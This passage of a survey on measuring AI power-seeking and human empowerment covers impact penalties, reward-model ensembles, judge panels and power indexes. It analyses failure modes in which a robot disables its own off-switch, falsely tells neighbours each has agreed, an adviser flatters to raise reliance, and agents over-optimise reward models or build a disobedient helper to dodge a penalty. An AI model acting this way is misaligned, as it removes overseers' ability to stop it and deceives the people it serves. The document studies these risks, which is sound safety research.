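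One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also needs information about what every bystander can do, and somebody has to decide how much a bystander counts compared with the user.

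### The side effects of a fairer objective

Heitzig and Potham's objective includes each person's power and gives the most weight to the people with the least, so a trapped bystander would matter a great deal. One attractive consequence of the objective is that, if a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, the system would ask for confirmation once before acting, under plausible assumptions about how much delay matters.

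Its effect on off-switches is more worrying. Suppose a person has 100 bits of individual power with a robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can also choose whether the robot runs, but each step on pause reduces their power by 10 bits. If the person would pause the robot 5 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.5 bits, so the robot leaves the button working. At 20 percent, the loss is 2 bits, which is more than the button adds, so the robot disables it. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the robot disables the button if the person would pause it for more than about one step in 11.

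A button that destroys the robot also adds one bit, but a person who presses it permanently loses 10 bits. The robot will therefore usually disable that button, even if the person is unlikely to press it.

The measure may describe this case accurately, since people do lose abilities when a useful machine stops. But using it as the robot's objective gives the robot a reason to overrule the person. That reason gets stronger the more the person depends on the robot and the more often they want to stop it, which is the opposite of what anyone who sees the button as a safeguard would want.

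Heitzig and Potham expect other side effects. A robot doing research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. It might also mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbours would both benefit from sharing tools, but each expects the other to refuse. The robot could increase both neighbours' power by telling each, falsely, that the other has already agreed.

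They suggest that the robot should maximise the measure only softly, choosing better-scoring actions more often but not always, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A penalty could discourage it from creating false beliefs about other people. The robot could also use the measure as a constraint, pursuing an ordinary task while avoiding actions expected to reduce long-term human power. This would remove the incentive to keep increasing people's power by dubious means, but it might not protect the off-switch, because letting people destroy a useful robot could violate the constraint.

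### When advice changes what a person wants

An AI system that only gives advice cannot disable a button itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models how it could still reduce a person's power, by increasing their *reliance*, the share of decisions in which they simply do what it recommends. Reliance grows or fades with each message:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

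Here δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades, and η (eta) is how strongly the message encourages it, for example through flattery.

Suppose the adviser's reward is the person's approval, and reliance doesn't fade during a conversation. A flattering first message is slightly less useful, which lowers approval by 0.1 points, but it raises reliance from 0 to 1 percent. People who rely on the adviser rate it more highly, so the extra reliance adds 0.01 points for every later message. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains are worth 0.097 points if 14 messages follow and 0.102 points if 15 do. The best policy therefore includes some flattery in a conversation of 16 messages but none in one of 15.

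A limit on the effect of each message may not prevent this. The paper shows that no message can shift a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance, so a limit set at that level never blocks anything while reliance grows. Its own index instead uses a fixed baseline, which is what the person could have attained without the adviser at the start:

loss of power = displacement + lost guarantee − credit

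*Displacement* is how much worse the person's situation has become. The *lost guarantee* is the difference between what they could attain alone from their current situation and what they can be sure of attaining no matter what the adviser recommends. The *credit* is what they get back because the actual adviser is better than the worst possible one.

Suppose a person relies on the adviser for 40 percent of decisions, each worth 1 point if the person chooses well, and the adviser always recommends the right choice. Per decision, displacement is 0, the lost guarantee is 0.4 and the credit is 0.4, so the credit cancels the lost guarantee and the loss is zero. Yet the person would suffer if the adviser began giving bad advice. Anyone worried about domination should therefore look at the lost guarantee separately.

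The index evaluates everything by the person's initial goals and assumes that the person still acts on them. The paper leaves influence on those goals to future work, which is a serious gap for an indicator of AI's influence on people. Suppose someone wants to write a novel, but after a year of conversations with an AI adviser only wants to chat with it. The index records no loss as long as they could still write the novel just as well if they chose to.

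A researcher could instead judge the person's actual choices by their original goals. The abandoned novel would then count as a loss, but so would a move from law to nursing that someone made on good advice and never regretted. Judging by present goals has the opposite fault of counting neither as a loss. To tell manipulation from an ordinary change of mind, the researcher has to look at how the goals changed, which none of these baselines records.

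### The case for a shared core

Many of these failures come from a measure's baseline or from how it combines its parts. Measures built for different purposes could still share a core estimate of how well a given actor could attain a given goal in a given situation.

AUP's auxiliary values and Heitzig and Potham's capabilities are both estimates of this kind. Heitzig and Potham describe their capabilities as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, and they keep these estimates separate from later choices about how to combine them across goals, people, points in time and uncertain outcomes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also start from estimates of how well others will do. An agent can then consider the average result, the worst case, the worst-off individual, or only losses compared with the start.

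Suppose the office robot needs a mop from the store room. It takes a spare key for the store room and the only key for the meeting room. The staff can now get into the meeting room only half the time. The table shows each party's chance of getting into each room.

| | Robot, store room | Robot, meeting room | Staff, store room | Staff, meeting room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
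| Robot takes only the key it needs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot takes both keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A penalty on changes in the robot's own abilities, compared with doing nothing, is 1 + 1 = 2. A detector that counts only gains beyond what the task requires gives 1. An indicator of concentration, the robot's share of all access in the office, rises from 0 to 2/3.5, or 57 percent. All three results come from the same estimates.

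A common core could also let researchers prove a result once and apply it to every measure that shares the core. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* ranks one situation above another when an agent in the first can bring about every future available in the second, and others besides. Measures that never fall when an agent gains options can't contradict this ranking, so they can disagree only about pairs of situations that it leaves unranked. The paper uses this ranking to prove that relying more on an adviser never increases a person's power on any such measure. The proof assumes that the adviser could recommend anything the person might do, and that the person ignores the advice when making their own plans.

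This result doesn't cover individual power if people make mistakes. As the menu example showed, a person's individual power can drop when they go from 9 buttons to 20, even though the original 9 are still there. So even with a shared core, researchers would still have to decide whether an option counts when a person is likely to misuse it.

### The satisfaction floor

Estimating what people could attain usually requires a model of goals they aren't currently pursuing, which usage logs can't supply. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proposed a way to connect the theory with logs. Their *satisfaction floor* is a minimum for goal revelation, the amount an observer learns about a person's goal from what happens. It needs only two statistics:

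- *Efficacy* is the share of sessions in which people got what they were after.
- *Specificity* is the average number of goals, from a fixed list, that a session satisfied, whether or not the person wanted them.

If p is the efficacy and q is the specificity divided by the number of goals on the list, the formula is:

floor = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In effect, it compares how often people get what they want with how often they would get it by chance. The table applies it to a help desk where users might want any of eight things, so its highest possible value is 3 bits.

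| What the help desk does | Efficacy | Specificity | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually does what users ask, and little else | 80% | 1 | 1.72 bits |
| Does what users ask half the time | 50% | 1 | 0.60 bits |
| Does most things for everyone | 80% | 6.4 | 0 bits |
| Does four things, but never the right one | 0% | 4 | 1 bit |

The help desk that does most things for everyone scores zero because its users succeed no more often than chance, so the score excludes the kind of luck that inflates POWER. But the help desk that never does what users want still scores 1 bit, because an observer can rule out that the user wanted any of the four things it did. The floor therefore doesn't measure attainment, and anyone using it should check that efficacy is above chance.

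The calculation needs reliable labels for what each user wanted and got, and it assumes that every goal on the list is equally likely. A log also leaves out people who have stopped asking. If users gradually gave up on difficult requests, efficacy could rise while they became less able to get what they originally wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring but not for training, because rewarding a system for its own measurements corrupts them. Suppose a help desk has an efficacy of 80 percent and a specificity of 2, because it often fixes a second problem without being asked. Its floor is 0.96 bits. If it stops fixing second problems and specificity falls to 1, the floor rises to 1.72 bits, even though people get what they asked for no more often than before and many get less help.

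### What a common core would leave different

A common core would reduce the confusion among existing measures. Researchers could tell whether two results differ because of the baseline, the people included or the way of combining goals, and they could reuse estimates instead of starting again for each purpose.

It would not supply the missing data. The satisfaction floor describes the users of one service and does not measure how much power the company that runs the service has over a ministry. Estimates of attainment also cannot show why the robot took the meeting-room key, so a tester who wants to measure propensity still needs evidence about motives.

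The difference in optimisation pressure would also remain, and a common core could make its effects worse. Suppose the estimates leave out what a robot can achieve through a disobedient helper. A robot trained on the penalty may learn to build such a helper. A detector and an indicator based on the same estimates would then both miss this, with the detector raising no flag and the indicator showing no shift in power.

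## Is an ensemble of measures better than a single one?

Using several measures is an obvious precaution against a mistake in shared estimates, but "several measures" can mean three things, each of which protects against a different kind of mistake.

### Three kinds of plurality

A designer can apply one definition of power to many goals, as attainable utility preservation (AUP) does with its auxiliary rewards. This protects against an unlucky choice of goals. If the office robot's only auxiliary reward is for sorting the post, it can jam the meeting-room door without a penalty. Adding a reward for watering the plants in that room fixes this. But adding rewards can't fix flaws in the definition itself, so the penalty for building a disobedient helper, which is zero with 30 auxiliary rewards, would still be zero with 3,000.

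A researcher can instead combine different definitions into one score, such as an average of empowerment and individual power. This can offset a flaw in one definition if the others don't share it.

Finally, a researcher can report several measures side by side, such as a company's share of the world's AI chips and how often it gets the laws it lobbies for. This doesn't correct errors in the measures, but it lets readers see that a company is strong in one respect and weak in another, which a total would hide. It only works when people read the results, because a training process needs one number to maximise. A designer who wants to use several measures in an impact penalty therefore has to combine them.

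### Combining definitions

The earlier example was a choice between unlocking four rooms for a person who wants to enter one of them and leaving the person with a board of seven switches. For each option, the table shows two measures of the person's power, in bits, and three ways of combining them. The floor is the minimum for goal revelation that follows from individual power.

| | Switches | Rooms |
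|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 | 3.7 |
| Floor | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Average after dividing each measure by its higher score | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 |

The plain average favours the switches, because empowerment varies more than the floor and so dominates the total. Rescaling the measures first makes the average favour the rooms. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the scaling, and no fact about power shows which scaling is correct.

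Taking the lower score also favours the rooms, but in this case it isn't really an ensemble, because the floor never exceeds empowerment and so is always the score used.

Combining measures is more promising when they miss different things. A penalty on the staff's losses would apply when a disobedient helper locks them out, and AUP would discourage the robot from collecting keys that nobody else needs. The designer still has to decide how to weigh a key held by the robot against a locked-out employee.

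### Why random goals can stand in for the right one

AUP's auxiliary rewards can be useful even when they are random. Designers may give a robot the wrong reward function and correct it later. The robot should still be able to do the right task then, but nobody can write that task down in advance. Turner treats this as a game in which the person reveals the objective later, and the agent does best by maximising its expected performance across the plausible objectives. This is a good argument for averaging over many goals when one of them may turn out to be the right one.

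Random goals help only if an agent's ability to pursue them tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues give the example that going hiking means you can't reach the airport as quickly. Similarly, a flat battery makes the office robot worse at cleaning, watering plants and sorting post, so a reward for any of these tasks could be used to detect the problem.

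Random auxiliary rewards register broad damage much more reliably than narrow damage. Suppose each reward has one final state as its target, chosen at random. If an action puts half of all final states permanently out of reach, a single reward has a 50 percent chance of losing its target. With five rewards, the chance that at least one loses its target is 97 percent. But if the action closes off only one state in 100, that chance is 5 percent with five rewards and 26 percent with 30. Such narrow damage can still matter a great deal, for example if it means losing access to the only cupboard with a defibrillator.

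A larger sample doesn't help at all with losses that fall only on other people, because every auxiliary reward leaves them out.

### The average change or the largest

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary rewards and is considering two actions. Throwing away the only meeting-room key would greatly reduce its ability to water the plants but barely affect the other two goals. Letting its battery run down would affect all three equally.

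| Action | Changes in the three auxiliary values | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away the key | 0.1, 0.1 and 2.4 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Let the battery run down | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under a penalty on the average, running down the battery is slightly worse, while under a penalty on the largest change, throwing away the key is much worse. The average is better if the three goals are equally likely guesses at what people will want and the designer cares about the expected loss. The largest change is better if ruining any one of the goals would be unacceptable.

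The largest change is also more sensitive to errors than the average. Suppose an action changes nothing, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average measured change is then about 0.08 however many rewards there are. The largest is about 0.16 with five rewards and 0.23 with 30. A designer who adds rewards under this rule makes the robot more cautious about harmless actions, and has to lower the penalty's weight to compensate.

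Some designers rank different concerns instead of adding them up. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) strictly ranks keeping the off-switch accessible above a penalty like AUP's, and that penalty above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for disabling the switch. But the smallest difference in a higher-ranked concern outweighs any gain in a lower one, so a small error in the estimates at the top could stop the robot from doing useful work.

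### From thirty rewards to one

In Turner and colleagues' first AUP experiments, in 2019, each auxiliary reward gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. They used 30 rewards by default, but five were enough in the world with the crate. They took this as evidence that the abilities to pursue different goals are correlated, arguing that they would otherwise have needed an enormous number of random rewards to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". Adding more rewards reduced side effects further without hurting performance on the task. However, these worlds had only dozens of states, so a small sample of rewards covered them fairly well.

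A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

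They used just one auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while they collected images of the game. They then trained a neural network to compress each image into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could earn this reward. It then spent about four million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight gradually increased.

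For comparison, the researchers trained agents without a penalty, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. Another agent lost points for every cell that differed from the start of the game. The table compares AUP, which also used PPO, with PPO without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
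| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The agent that lost points for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing no matter what the agent did.

One auxiliary reward was therefore enough to reduce side effects in all four tasks, but the result depended on how the researchers generated it. When they instead used a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task where new cells appeared at random but changed little in the others. The compressed images probably gave the agent a reward that was easier to learn than the weighted sum was.

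The researchers tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards in the first task. The most surprising result was that more than two worked poorly, the opposite of what they had found in the small worlds, and they couldn't explain why. This is weak evidence against variety, because the network still compressed each image into one number and the researchers calculated every auxiliary reward from that number. The extra rewards were therefore the same reward again, or rescaled copies of it, each with a separately trained estimate. This doesn't explain why adding copies made the results worse.

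They also varied how many numbers the network used to describe an image, since more numbers allow more varied rewards. Using more numbers usually led to more side effects, and the rewards were harder to learn. A designer may therefore face a trade-off between covering many different goals and estimating a few of them well. Each additional reward also took another million training steps.

Later researchers have kept using several evaluations but changed what goes into them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) averages only the losses across several value functions. This would not penalize the robot for welcome gains, but it would also not penalize it for disabling its off-switch. Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting penalty replaces auxiliary rewards with arbitrary scoring functions.

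### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested ensembles more thoroughly on *reward models*, which predict how much people will like a language model's answers. A developer can train the language model to score well on a reward model, or generate many answers and pick the one with the highest score. Either method tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation*, another instance of Goodhart's law, occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

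Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some experiments they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Picking the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble gave results about 30 percent better than with a single model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75 percent better when a quarter were wrong. With wrong labels, using the average still led to over-optimisation, but using the lowest score or the penalised average didn't.

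When researchers trained the language model instead of picking answers, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation only with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the rules, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent it, and at that size it made the answers noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and were less optimistic. They compared ensembles of five reward models that had separate *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text, with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in the later, shorter stage. Ensembles helped more when their members differed more. In one test, reward models were used to select summaries from many candidates, and a larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with the original model's. It scored the selected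 summary higher in 85.3 percent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90 percent with a separate-pretraining ensemble.

Even in the more varied ensembles, every member had learned to overrate the same features, so combining their scores did not correct the error. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human data on helpfulness were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, about 50 percent were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, however, they became shorter and left out numbers, because fewer details leave less room for error.

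The two studies also disagree about how to combine scores. Coste and colleagues favoured the cautious rules, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also argues for using the lowest score, which in an impact penalty corresponds to using the largest change. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score worked worse overall and that using the average was best or close to best.

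A recent comparison supports averaging the scores, or at least doesn't support anything more complicated. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, all written by a small language model that was usually wrong. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer in 10 percent of the problems, compared with about 7 percent for a typical single reward model. Five other rules, including one that used the lowest score, got between 7.5 and 10.8 percent, and none differed clearly from the average. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer in about 37 percent, so most of the possible improvement would come from better judges rather than better ways of combining them.

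### When errors don't cancel

A theorem supports using ensembles if their members' errors average out to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, the loss from using imperfect reward models shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so using four times as many models halves the loss. The proof does not cover models that all err in the same direction.

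Several evaluators often do lean the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula shows how many independent judges a panel is worth:

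effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r = 0, nine judges count as nine independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, at which nine judges count as only about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and the 94 percent Kohli predicted for independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

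This comparison understates the panel's value a little, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by looking at the human answers. Someone without those answers might have picked the worst judge, which was right 64 percent of the time. The panel also beat the average judge by about 4.5 points on the first set. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to guard against choosing a bad judge, even though its nine members' opinions aren't independent.

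When a tester uses a panel of judges to detect power-seeking, disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and all of them may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation from the judges' scores alone can distinguish such cases without further assumptions. The tester needs an outside check, such as a record of which permissions the system used.

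Shared errors matter even more if the system trains against the panel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems using other models' judgements as its reward. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but in both cases it eventually kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

These experiments concern the quality of answers, not power, but the lesson probably carries over to impact penalties. Thirty auxiliary rewards that all leave out the disobedient helper are like nine judges that make the same mistake, and an agent can lower its penalty by exploiting the omission. Adding one measure of other people's options might help more than adding another 30 measures of the agent's own options. *UMM-RM* (2025) also notes that ensembles often need more computing to train and run.

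### One index or separate indicators

Societal indicators raise a different problem, because their parts often measure different things rather than measuring the same thing with different errors. A composite index combines several indicators into one number, so each needs a weight. Suppose a company scores 90 out of 100 for resources and 20 for its ability to compel others, while a ministry scores 30 and 70. With equal weights, the company scores higher overall, 55 to 50. If compulsion gets 60 percent of the weight, the ministry scores higher, 54 to 48.

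The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a high score make up for a low one. A *geometric mean*, which for two scores is the square root of their product, penalises uneven scores. With equal weights, it gives the company 42 and the ministry 46, so the order changes again.

Such reversals happen in published indexes. When *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) changed two weights in the media company Tortoise's index of countries' AI development, Canada and South Korea swapped places. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016), a study of the OECD's Better Life Index, warns that small changes in weights can cause large shifts in rank, and argues that no set of weights has priority unless users agree on a theoretical reason for it.

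Other indexes are much more stable. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Its ranking correlated at 0.995 with one that used equal weights and at 0.982 with one that used a geometric mean. Under the geometric mean, the average country moved about one place. Italy moved most, from 24th to 29th, because it scored 55 for its research environment and only 5 for professional readiness. In tests of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), weights and methods mattered for only a few countries, mainly in the middle of the ranking.

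Changing the weights in an index can leave the overall picture the same but reverse the ranking of individual cases. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, scored laws and policies on misinformation from around the world. Each gets 1 point for coverage, 1 for the power to require corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. With equal weights instead, the comparison between regions of the world looked the same. But a law that provides for coverage, fines and imprisonment would score 9 under the original weights and 3 under equal ones, while a law that provides for everything except imprisonment would score 7 and 4. The choice of weights therefore changes which of the two governments appears to have more power over speech.

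The weights in an index matter more when its indicators diverge, because indicators that agree give a similar ranking under any weighting. Indicators of power would diverge if AI companies gained economic power while governments kept political control, and someone tracking the concentration of power would then most need to see them separately. The case for separate indicators therefore seems stronger for power concentration than for an index whose parts usually move together.

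Reporting indicators separately has drawbacks too. A minister who has to decide whether to investigate a company can't easily act on 72 numbers, the minimum the AI Power Disparity Index would need. One number is easier to remember, compare and put in a law. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines three dimensions with equal weights, so it is easy to understand and criticise. If researchers don't combine the indicators, readers will do it themselves, perhaps without noticing what weights they are using. A company can also point to whichever indicator makes it look least powerful.

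Publishing an index together with its parts answers some of these objections, especially if the researchers also show how much the result depends on their choices. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes a way to do this by recalculating the index many times with different weights, methods of filling in missing data and methods of combining the parts. If a company ranks first in nearly all the versions, critics can't attribute that rank to the choice of weights. If it ranks anywhere from second to ninth, the researchers should report that range instead of a single rank.

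A regulator could also use separate indicators without weighting them, by opening an investigation whenever any one crosses its threshold. This is equivalent to the rule of the largest change and has the same weakness. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to an investigation, but not if it leads to breaking up a company.
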